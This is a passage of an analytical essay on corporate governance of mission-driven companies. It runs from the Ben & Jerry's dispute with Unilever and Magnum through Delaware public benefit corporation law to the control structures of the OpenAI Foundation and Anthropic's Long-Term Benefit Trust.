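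On 4 September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive behaviour and of sending about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her lawyers call the allegations an attempt to intimidate her over her support for Palestinian rights, and she has also brought a defamation case. Cohen and Greenfield have since explored a plan to separate the brand and give its employees a stake, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*.

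### How much went wrong, and who caused it

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. They acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and a press report they cite linked the roughly 6% fall in the share price to rising commodity costs. They also mention the departure of Unilever's chief executive, but a headline in their footnotes connects it to a "GSK debacle", a failed attempt to buy part of the drug maker GSK. New York's pension fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of the company. The boycott certainly cost Unilever money, though probably much less than $10 billion, and it caused legal trouble and took up management time. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to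 one of the disputes in the study.

The damage to the directors' mission is clearer. They wanted less ice cream sold in the territories, and their decision led to a permanent right to sell it there. But the directors lost because Unilever, which granted that right, could transfer the business in Israel without their agreement. The case can therefore also be read as a warning against giving a mission body a duty without the power to carry it out. Fried and Reiter partly allow for this when they suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power.

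Fried and Reiter think the boycott was not part of the directors' job at all. The merger documents listed eleven social priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone for cattle, and described the mission as nonpartisan. In 2000 Ben & Jerry's even agreed to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. But the same documents committed the company to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", and the board could object to uses of the brand that it thought damaged its integrity. Both readings are reasonable, which supports the complaint about missions. Unilever could easily show that the licence was making money, but neither side could as easily show what the mission required.

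Magnum's control of Ben & Jerry's has not ended the brand's political activism. A spokesperson told Food Processing, for *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), that Ben & Jerry's had recently taken positions on immigration enforcement, refugees and voting rights. Cohen says it has gone quiet when it matters most. The company has an interest in its own version, but even an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to continue activism that customers like. This gives some support to the case for shareholders, but less where customers do not notice or do not mind the harm a company does to others.

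### Asking shareholders what they value

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue for giving shareholders the last word without assuming that they want only money. Friedman had supposed that shareholders who care about a cause can spend their dividends on it. Hart and Zingales answer that this works only if shareholders can repair harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. A shareholder worried about mass shootings, for example, might prefer that a retailer stop selling high-capacity magazines, because donating her dividends to a gun control campaign would achieve less. Hart and Zingales therefore argue that the company should ask its shareholders to vote on how much profit to give up.

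A shareholder can make opposite choices when she votes and when she sells her shares. Suppose a company has a million shares worth $100 each. Switching to a dirtier process would raise the price to $110 a share but do $50 million of damage to people living nearby. One investor owns 100 shares and cares a little about strangers, counting each dollar they lose as a tenth of a cent of her own. When she votes on the switch, she considers what would happen if her vote were decisive. She would gain $1,000, but the damage would matter to her as much as losing $50,000, so she votes against it.

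Now suppose that a buyer who plans to use the dirty process offers $105 a share, provided that holders of more than half the shares accept. The buyer can later force out anyone who refuses at the old price of $100. If most of the others accept, the damage will happen whatever the shareholder does, and refusing will cost her $500. If too few accept, the offer fails and she keeps her shares. Her decision affects the neighbours only if her 100 shares determine whether the offer succeeds. If the chance of that is one in 10,000, selling raises the neighbours' expected damage by $5,000, which matters to her about as much as losing $5. So she sells, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way, even though most of them would have voted against the dirty process.

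Hart and Zingales call the tendency of companies to lose their social commitments in this way "amoral drift". The board that Unilever accepted in 2000 was meant to prevent this drift in the company it was buying. Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote directly on such questions, which would give weight to shareholders' values without giving power to people nobody can remove.

This protection depends on how much shareholders care about other people. If the investor in the example cared a hundred times less about strangers, she would treat the $50 million of damage as a loss of $500 and vote for the dirty process to gain $1,000. The neighbours would have no say in either case, although investors who own a slice of the whole market may have financial reasons to care about harm. Shareholder votes may also fail for political reasons. Fried and Reiter cite a 2026 working paper by the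 legal scholar Mark Roe, who argues that the forces that blocked progressive laws in the United States also blocked shareholders' attempts to push companies in the same direction. If he is right, votes on social questions may fail in the same places as legislation.

### What two failures can prove

Fried and Reiter study three companies and count two failures. OpenAI is a doubtful example, since WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman over trust, not safety, and nobody knows whether the company became less safe as a result. The other, Ben & Jerry's, went two decades without an open conflict. Fried and Reiter accept that such arrangements may work for a long time, or even indefinitely, and say only that ignoring what happened at both companies would be unwise.

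They also do not compare mission bodies with ordinary boards. Directors whom shareholders can remove also lose large sums on plans that backfire. Unilever's management, which answered to investors, had agreed to the Ben & Jerry's board. Unless we know roughly how often ordinary boards fail in this way, it is hard to say whether mission bodies are worse or their failures are just easier to notice.

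Ben & Jerry's is also an odd test of a safeguard against dangerous products, because the dispute was about a political position and the company's products posed little risk to anyone who did not buy them. The case shows how far directors may go for a cause, but not whether they could recognise a dangerous product or would be right to stop it. If an AI company's board blocks a dangerous release, investors can see the lost profit, but nobody can observe the disaster the board prevented. Under Fried and Reiter's definition, a board that hurts investors while serving its mission is not in double trouble. In practice, though, people looking back would struggle to distinguish that board from one that had blocked a harmless product.

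Supporters of shareholder control can fairly point to the same uncertainty. A well-intentioned mission body could hold back a medical AI system for years because of a mistaken fear, and neither investors nor the patients who would have benefited could remove its members. This is a reason to make the body accountable to someone, but not necessarily to investors, who would be the wrong judges of a delay that costs them money and protects other people.

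Friedman answered that government should look after those other people. His division of labour works if officials understand a danger and set limits before companies cause harm. They can often do this with factory smoke, because inspectors can measure it and doctors have studied its effects for decades. It is much harder when a company is about to release something new that it understands better than any official does. Friedman's rule would still require executives to respect ethical custom, but custom also takes time to form around a new technology.

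On this point Fried and Reiter are closer to their opponents than their title suggests. They accept that AI could be a major threat to humanity, that government has limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology, and that mission bodies inside AI companies could therefore benefit society. They say they do not know whether it is good for society that investors cannot remove OpenAI's mission directors. They advise regulators not to rely on companies to create such bodies voluntarily, and they expect one or two cautious companies to achieve little if rivals rush to sell whatever those companies give up. They also recognise that letting investors remove a mission body weakens its power to protect the public. That may be good for investors, but the study does not show that it is good for people who own no shares.

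## The case for giving a mission body the last word

Friedman's division of labour leaves a gap when a company learns of a danger before any official does, and supporters of mission bodies want to fill it from inside the company. Suppose that a week before a launch, an AI developer's engineers discover that their new model can help an amateur break into hospital networks. No law forbids the release, regulators have not heard of the problem, and a rival plans to launch the same month. The chief executive, the investors and the staff who own shares all stand to gain from the launch. The damage could cost more than the company owns, so the threat of lawsuits is a weak deterrent. Supporters argue that somebody who has seen the engineers' results and earns nothing from the launch should be able to stop it, and that those who would profit should not be able to remove that person for doing so.

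### Tying the company's hands

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought the profit motive was inadequate to control the risks of their products, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a critical study in the Harvard Law Review. They would have had little room to act on that belief in an ordinary start-up. Fan and Nguyen write that venture capital firms usually take board seats along with their shares. Together, these firms often hold most of the votes, which gives them influence over who runs the company and whether to sell it.

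A founder who promises to put safety first may mean it, but the promise becomes harder to keep once a competitor is ahead. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Ørberg see nonprofit control as a way to make such a promise binding. If a nonprofit holds the deciding votes, investors cannot rewrite the company's purpose without its consent. The nonprofit's leaders also have less to gain from giving in to investors, because the law forbids them to pay themselves its surplus. Eldar and Ørberg count the responsible development of AI among the purposes nonprofit control can serve, but they warn that it is hard to make it work when outside investors influence the managers.

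Other supporters think a mission can also be good for business. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) point out that nonprofit businesses thrive in industries from AI to brewing, although in standard theory, shareholder control is essential to good management. They argue that people work hard for an organisation whose purpose they share (summarised in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Shared purpose can then replace pay in shares, which may even weaken that purpose. If this is right, OpenAI's decision to give its staff a stake in profits may have made the mission matter less to them. But a developer that competes for a few hundred specialists might struggle to hire them without offering shares.

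Supporters can also answer the complaint that nobody can measure whether a company benefits humanity. A mission body could have the last word only on whether a product is safe enough to release, which engineers can break down into tests and other experts can check afterwards. A body with this narrow job would be easier to hold to account than the Ben & Jerry's directors, whose mission included eliminating injustice. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen much broader missions, though, so this answer works better for future bodies than for existing ones.

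### What a public benefit corporation has to do

A mission lock is any legal device that makes a company's purpose hard to change. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware has offered this form since 2013, and it is a fairly weak lock on its own.

Under § 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation exists to make a profit and to produce at least one specific public benefit, which it must name in its charter. The benefit can be almost any good effect on people or communities other than the shareholders, including a reduction in harm. Section 365 requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the stated benefit, and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

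The law sets no minimum weight for any of the three. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or only a fifth. They could also give it nine-tenths. The board in the hospital example could delay the model because of the danger or release it because of the revenue, and either decision could satisfy § 365. Under that section, directors meet their duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

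The hospitals could not sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, because under § 365 directors owe outsiders no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. They might still sue the company under ordinary injury law, but only after the harm was done. Under § 367, a suit over the balance must come from shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a private company valued at $852 billion, as OpenAI was during the Musk trial, 2% is worth about $17 billion. Few holders of that much stock are likely to sue to make the company earn less. Even if they won, the directors would probably owe no damages unless they had a personal conflict of interest, because a charter can excuse them.

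Public benefit corporation status is also not hard to give up. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a section on the votes required for certain amendments and mergers, but the current version does not. A board can therefore propose dropping the public benefit and shareholders can approve it through the ordinary process for amending the charter.

### The first court ruling

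No court had ruled on these directors' duties until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of MPower Financing. MPower is a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. According to the shareholders' complaint, as recounted in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (Cook, 2026), the company ran short of money in January 2025, when its loan terms required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two investment funds offered to rescue it. They already owned 25.5% of its stock, and it owed them nearly $109 million.

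In return, the funds wanted the right to convert the debt into shares at a price that ended up at $2.25, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round in 2021. Converting the debt would raise their stake to about 85%. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors took legal and financial advice, looked for other offers and approved the deal without a shareholder vote.

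When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its board must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. Cook held that this duty does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, who have other interests to balance. The protection in § 365 was enough to decide the case, so he left open whether courts should look more closely at how such a board sells control. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that he read "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" as ruling out only decisions that waste the company's assets. The shareholders had complained mainly that the committee did not search properly for a better deal, and had not challenged its balancing of interests as a whole.

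Simmerman and colleagues conclude that boards should have significant protection and flexibility if they act rationally, without conflicts of interest and on good information. These lawyers are partners in a firm that advises companies on adopting the form, and Simmerman also advised on Anthropic's trust, but the ruling supports their reading. Directors who study the evidence and then turn down a lucrative release can expect to defeat investors who sue over the lost profit.

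But directors who approve the release have the same protection. Nobody in the MPower case sued on behalf of the students, and Cook did not have to decide how much weight the board owed to its mission. Two large investors gained from the directors' freedom, getting a path to control over the objections of most of the other owners. A company that urgently needs cash can still give control to whoever provides it, whatever public benefit its charter names.

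### Charters, special shares, nonprofits and trusts

Founders who want stronger protection for the mission can put a stricter purpose clause in the charter. Section 365 lets a charter treat a failure to balance interests as a breach of loyalty, which would expose directors to damages that the company could otherwise excuse. A charter can also rank the interests, as OpenAI's does by requiring directors to consider only the mission on matters of safety and security. These clauses require directors to do what they would otherwise only be permitted to do. But shareholders would still have to sue to enforce them, and the board and shareholders can together repeal them unless someone else has a veto.

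A special share can provide that veto. Even if it pays no dividends, it can give its holder the right to elect most of the directors or to block a change of purpose. The holder can go to court if the company ignores these rights, but the share itself does not oblige the holder to use them, or to use them for the mission. Other shareholders could also weaken the share by enlarging the board. If it elects four of seven directors, for example, adding four seats that other investors fill would leave its holder with a minority. Anthropic's charter prevents this by requiring the special shareholder's consent to a larger board unless that shareholder fills at least half the new seats.

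If a nonprofit holds the controlling shares, its directors have a legal duty to pursue its charitable purpose, and investors cannot vote to end that duty. This is the only one of these devices that normally gives a public official the job of defending the mission, because the state attorney general can enforce the duty. Attorneys general can also object to a restructuring, and those of Delaware and California set conditions for OpenAI's in 2025. But Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's view that these officials are too busy and understaffed to police charities properly.

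American tax law adds another obstacle. A private foundation, usually a charity funded by one donor or a small group, can face a tax of up to 200% on its excess holdings if it keeps more than 20% of a business for too long. Other nonprofits face few such limits, but Eldar and Ørberg are concerned that American law also does little to protect them from the influence of outside investors.

A purpose trust avoids charity law. Its trustees hold property, such as a special share, for a stated purpose instead of for named people. Since 2008 Delaware has allowed such trusts to last forever even if they are not charitable and have no identifiable beneficiary. The trustees must follow the purpose, but no beneficiary can sue them if they neglect it, so the trust's founders must decide who can enforce its terms and who can change them. The designers of Anthropic's trust gave both powers to sufficiently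 large groups of the company's shareholders. Such a trust can therefore be almost impossible or fairly easy to undo, depending on terms that the public may never see.

### Companies that foundations and trusts control

Supporters can point to several large companies that have prospered under owners whom investors cannot remove. A foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and appoints most of the company's directors, although investors in Denmark and the United States also own shares. A charitable trust has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and spends its income on a school. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the equity but has no control, while a separate trust casts 93% of the votes. In 2022, the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust and the other shares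 to a nonprofit that funds environmental causes.

Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found in a 2021 study that foundation-owned companies in Denmark performed strongly. Economists who study how owners control managers would expect such companies to do badly, since their managers have weaker incentives and they find it harder to raise capital. Eldar and Ørberg, who cite the study, say it also explored how the foundations govern their companies to achieve these strong results.

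The finding is evidence against the idea that directors become careless whenever investors cannot dismiss them. It is weaker evidence that foundation control makes companies succeed, because founders decide which businesses to leave to a foundation. Eldar and Ørberg note that many of these companies are famous brands or drug makers with patents, which provide the steady income a charity needs. Such businesses might have done just as well under other owners. Trust control can also cost a company's other owners money, as Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found in a study of Hershey cited by Fried and Reiter.

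A more serious objection is that these companies hardly ever face a sharp conflict between mission and profit, which is why Fried and Reiter left them out of their study. One of the four objectives of Novo Nordisk's foundation is to give the company a stable basis for its business. The other three are to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, and all three depend on money from the company. Hershey's trustees would breach their duty to the school if they appointed directors who put something else ahead of profit.

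Eldar and Ørberg largely agree but are more sympathetic to nonprofit control. They distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls to change how the business behaves, and they put Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Rolex in the first group. They think Novo Nordisk pursues profit much as its competitors do. In *Is It Really About Purpose?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), they argue that admirers of these companies, including the economist Colin Mayer, often oversimplify what nonprofit owners do.

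The objection is right about Novo Nordisk and Hershey. Their success shows that a foundation can look after a profitable business and keep outside investors, but not that it would stop a profitable product to protect strangers. The objection applies less fully to Patagonia, whose trust is supposed to keep production environmentally sustainable even if this leaves less money for the nonprofit. That is a real conflict between mission and profit, although no investor loses money by it. But the founding family still guides both the trust and the nonprofit, so Patagonia has not yet shown that the arrangement works without them. An AI developer that needs billions of dollars from investors also could not easily copy this arrangement.

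The comparison also suggests a danger for OpenAI. Eldar and Ørberg think its 2025 restructuring made it more like a company that earns money for a charity, since the nonprofit now owns 26% of the business and plans to spend the proceeds on causes such as health. Fried and Reiter stress that the nonprofit's legal purpose is still to ensure that AI benefits humanity, but concede that its directors may be less willing to sacrifice profit when they can spend part of it on causes they favour. If OpenAI's foundation becomes more like Hershey's trust, investors will have less to fear from it, but it will also be less likely to stop a dangerous release.

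### What a mission body would need

The supporters' case succeeds only if a mission body protects outsiders. To do that, the body must be independent of those who profit, know what the company's engineers know, have the power to stop a release and be willing to use it.

Eldar and Ørberg want legal reform to concentrate on independence from investors rather than from founders or donors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* would consider everyone with a stake in the profits, including staff paid in shares and technology companies that supply computing power. Public benefit corporation law does little to secure this independence, because owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A director with $50 million of shares would normally still count as disinterested when voting for a profitable release.

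The law also requires little disclosure. A public benefit corporation must report on its mission at least every two years, but only to shareholders, and its own board chooses the standards. An AI developer can release several models in that time. In 2023, OpenAI's directors found that they could not rely on their chief executive's account, so a mission body would need test results directly from the engineers and its own experts to interpret them. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. This would make particular directors responsible for asking about safety, but they would not be independent if investors chose them.

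The power to appoint directors is too slow on its own. If the board approves a release on Monday, replacing its members on Friday will not undo harm that has already happened. A veto works in time if the company needs the mission body's approval before it releases anything. The veto also has to cover workarounds, such as transferring the product to another company, which is how Unilever got past the Ben & Jerry's directors.

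Willingness is the hardest of the four to secure, because legal safeguards can protect people who act but cannot give them the resolve to do so. Taking away a director's shares removes a reason to approve a release without giving her a reason to block it. If she blocks one, she immediately faces angry staff and investors, and she can rarely show that she prevented any harm. From outside, a body too timid to intervene looks the same as one that has never needed to. The body could help the public tell the difference by publishing a list of the releases it has delayed or changed, with its reasons.

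## How OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust work

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders chooses most or all of the directors who run the business. At OpenAI, this body is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and one of its committees can also stop the release of a model. At Anthropic, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees choose a majority of the directors and leave product decisions to them. OpenAI's rules date from its restructuring in October 2025, and Anthropic adopted new voting rights for its stock market listing on 19 November 2026.

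### How the OpenAI Foundation controls the company

OpenAI's restructuring turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation holds 26% of its equity, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. At an ordinary company, the other shareholders could outvote it. But the Foundation also holds separate Class N stock, and as long as it keeps that stock, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In this agreement, OpenAI described its new structure and made a series of promises, and the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. Because the Foundation's control does not depend on its 26% stake, it would keep control even if OpenAI sold more shares to investors and the stake shrank.

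The Foundation's board has the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so others, such as a large majority of the other shareholders, may also be able to remove them. However, Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments*, which summarises the parallel conditions set by Delaware's attorney general, describes both powers as exclusive. Even if investors could remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

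The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to rewrite its stated public benefit, amend its governance guidelines, sell itself or material assets, or, with limited exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. If a buyer offered to take over OpenAI's models and run them without the mission, the Foundation could block the sale. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no such veto when Unilever transferred the ice cream business in Israel.

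Investors cannot take these powers away, but the Foundation can give them up, because under the memorandum its board decides whether to part with the Class N shares. The arrangement therefore depends on who sits on that board and whether they continue to want control.

### The rule that only the mission counts

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually must balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. On safety and security, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation instead requires directors to consider only the mission. The same rule applies to members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that OpenAI made to the two states and considers this rule the most important.

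Suppose OpenAI's directors learn that a new model could help attackers shut down a power grid, and that fixing the problem would cost $2 billion in lost sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger and decide to release the model without the fix. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to treat the loss to shareholders as a reason to release it.

They could still reach the same decision by counting the money as a benefit to the mission rather than to shareholders. A director might believe that humanity will be safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that it needs the $2 billion to do so. It would be hard for a court to tell whether she honestly believed this or was using it as an excuse.

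It is also not always clear which decisions concern safety. Most people would agree that releasing a model with a known security flaw does. It is less clear whether the rule covers a decision to give safety researchers less computing power, or to promise a customer an early launch date. If directors treat these as ordinary business decisions, they can go back to balancing competing interests. The rule is therefore strongest when someone has already identified a specific danger, and weaker for the many earlier decisions that determine whether anybody looks for one.

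### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It oversees how OpenAI handles safety and security when developing and deploying models. Under the memorandum, it can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This matters because a company may set its own thresholds too generously or fail to anticipate a new kind of danger.

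OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the company that would give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If this means the company must wait for the committee's answer before a release, the right is stronger than a power to step in. But the memorandum describes the right as consistent with OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, so it may have added little to what the committee could already do. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thought the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

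OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, leaves the first decision about releasing a model to the chief executive, and the committee acts as a check on that decision. As Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

To be an effective check, the foundation's safety and security committee has to know what the company's safety advisory group knows. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the board regularly receives, and anything else it gets about AI safety and security. But these rights cover only information that reaches the board. If managers kept an engineer's warning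 from the directors, as OpenAI's old board believed Altman had kept other matters from them, these rights would not entitle Kolter to see it.

He might instead get the warning through the Foundation's access to the company. OpenAI promised that the company would give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge, when the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could use this access to question engineers directly or have independent experts test a model, but it would have to know there was something to ask about or ask before every release.

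### Two boards with many of the same directors

The Foundation's board is supposed to supervise the company's board, but many of its members sit on both. Ellen Aprill, a scholar who helped reconstruct how OpenAI was previously structured, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she thought the overlap made it hard for directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

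The overlap also weakens the Foundation's power to replace company directors who approve a reckless release. If most of the Foundation's directors had voted for the release as members of the company's board, they would have to judge their own decision reckless and remove themselves. OpenAI agreed to train these directors every year on the duties they owe to each board, which may help them recognise a conflict but does not eliminate it.

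The two states therefore asked for some separation between the Foundation's board and the company's. Kolter may not be a director of the company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

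Christiano's appointment gives Delaware the second director it asked for, but it does not satisfy the literal wording of California's condition. That condition requires one of the people who were already Foundation directors in October 2025, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. It would have reduced the overlap between the boards by taking someone off the company's board, whereas OpenAI can meet Delaware's condition by adding someone to the Foundation's.

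Two separate directors are better than none, because they can ask questions, insist on a record of the answers and resign in public if their colleagues ignore them. But the directors who serve on both boards may still outvote them, and the memorandum requires only one member of the SSC, its chair, to stay off the company's board.

### What the attorneys general can do

The attorneys general obtained information and some time to act on it, but no vote on releases. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of the Class N shares. The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to study it at the Foundation's expense. California also gets advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and Delaware gets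 notice of significant changes in governance.

Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available to meet them every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than public benefit corporation law requires. Neither California nor OpenAI can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes about its terms.

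These conditions protect OpenAI's structure better than they protect the public from any particular decision. Officials would have three weeks to study a plan by the Foundation to sell its control of OpenAI and go to court. But the agreement would not require the company to tell them if it planned to release a dangerous model next week, and OpenAI could release several models between quarterly meetings.

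### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic described its arrangements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a listing expected to value the company at about $1.5 trillion. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so the document is better evidence than Anthropic's publicity of who holds which powers, though it is no better as evidence of how they will use them.

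The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together at most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
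| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | To elect and remove a majority of the board | No |

Class N shares give their holder control of the board at OpenAI but almost no votes at Anthropic. The technology companies that supply Anthropic with money and computing power hold its Class N shares, which carry the same economic rights as other investors' shares. If one of these companies sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares.

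Founder LLC's single share always has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. These matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each of the seven co-founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct it alone. If no majority forms, for example because three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

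The founders also own Class A shares. After the listing, each had about 3.2% of that class and 1.6% of the total votes, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61% of the votes on general matters while owning about 22% of the Class A stock. Founder LLC's share of the votes does not depend on how much stock the founders own, so they could give away nearly all of it and keep control, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock.

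Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve this structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. They evidently agreed, since the listing went ahead on those terms. The people who bought shares in November had no say, but Anthropic had warned them that Class A holders generally cannot change the result of a vote, "regardless of how they vote".

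### What the trust can and cannot do

The trust's single Class T share carries no vote in general shareholder matters, but it gives the trustees a say over directors. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the authorised seats, or four on a board of seven.

Press accounts have disagreed about one of those seats. Some reported that the trust chooses all four directors freely, and others that it needs the consent of a committee influenced by the founders to fill the last one. If it needed that consent, the trust could fill only three seats by itself, and the founders' side could deny it a majority. The cover of the prospectus supports the first account, because Anthropic describes one group of Class T directors, gives the trust authority over all of them and mentions no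 committee. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final November prospectus, gives the same division of power. But both descriptions contain the word "generally", which allows for exceptions, so the trust normally has power over all four seats, but that power may not be unconditional.

The trust has a majority of the authorised seats, but it has a majority of the votes only if it keeps its seats filled. If one of its four directors resigned, the remaining six directors could split three against three until the trustees found a successor.

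The trust has room for five trustees and had four when Anthropic filed its prospectus: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Unlike most people who could influence a release, they are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement might help preserve the mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

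Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The trustees' careers partly support him, since none of the four is known mainly for work on the dangers of AI. Their job is to choose directors, so they do not need to test models themselves. But they do need to recognise when those directors are handling a danger badly, and a trustee who cannot follow the technical dispute will have to rely on somebody who can.

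The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to persuade the board to do it, or replace directors until a majority was willing. They also do not run the company or set its strategy.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither manages Anthropic. The committee is in some ways the counterpart of OpenAI's SSC, but it belongs to the company's board, not to the trust, and the announced terms of the listing do not give it a comparable power to halt a release.

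The trust's hold on the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need a nominating committee made up of independent directors. Such committees look for new directors, and Nasdaq normally keeps managers off them so that managers do not pick their own supervisors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust exists to make the board less dependent on those who profit from the business, but in this case its power allowed one of the founders to help look for new directors.

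### After the founders leave

Founder LLC's 50.1% is not permanent. According to Libnanews, if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The two periods total about a year and a half.

Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. They could not change the board quickly, because it would split into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms. Companies once used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers. Even a buyer of every Class A share could replace only some of the directors at each annual meeting, and under Delaware's default rule shareholders can remove directors on a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct.

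The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would go on choosing a majority of the board. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust will run it afterwards. While the founders remain, the trust shares power with seven people who know the company far better than the trustees do. Once the founders have gone, nobody else will have a comparable block of votes.

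Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share to disappear or pass to someone else. According to KSL, it wrote in its filing that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the first court ruling on public benefit corporations showed that such provisions leave directors a great deal of freedom, so they would be a weak substitute for the trust.

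### The failsafe

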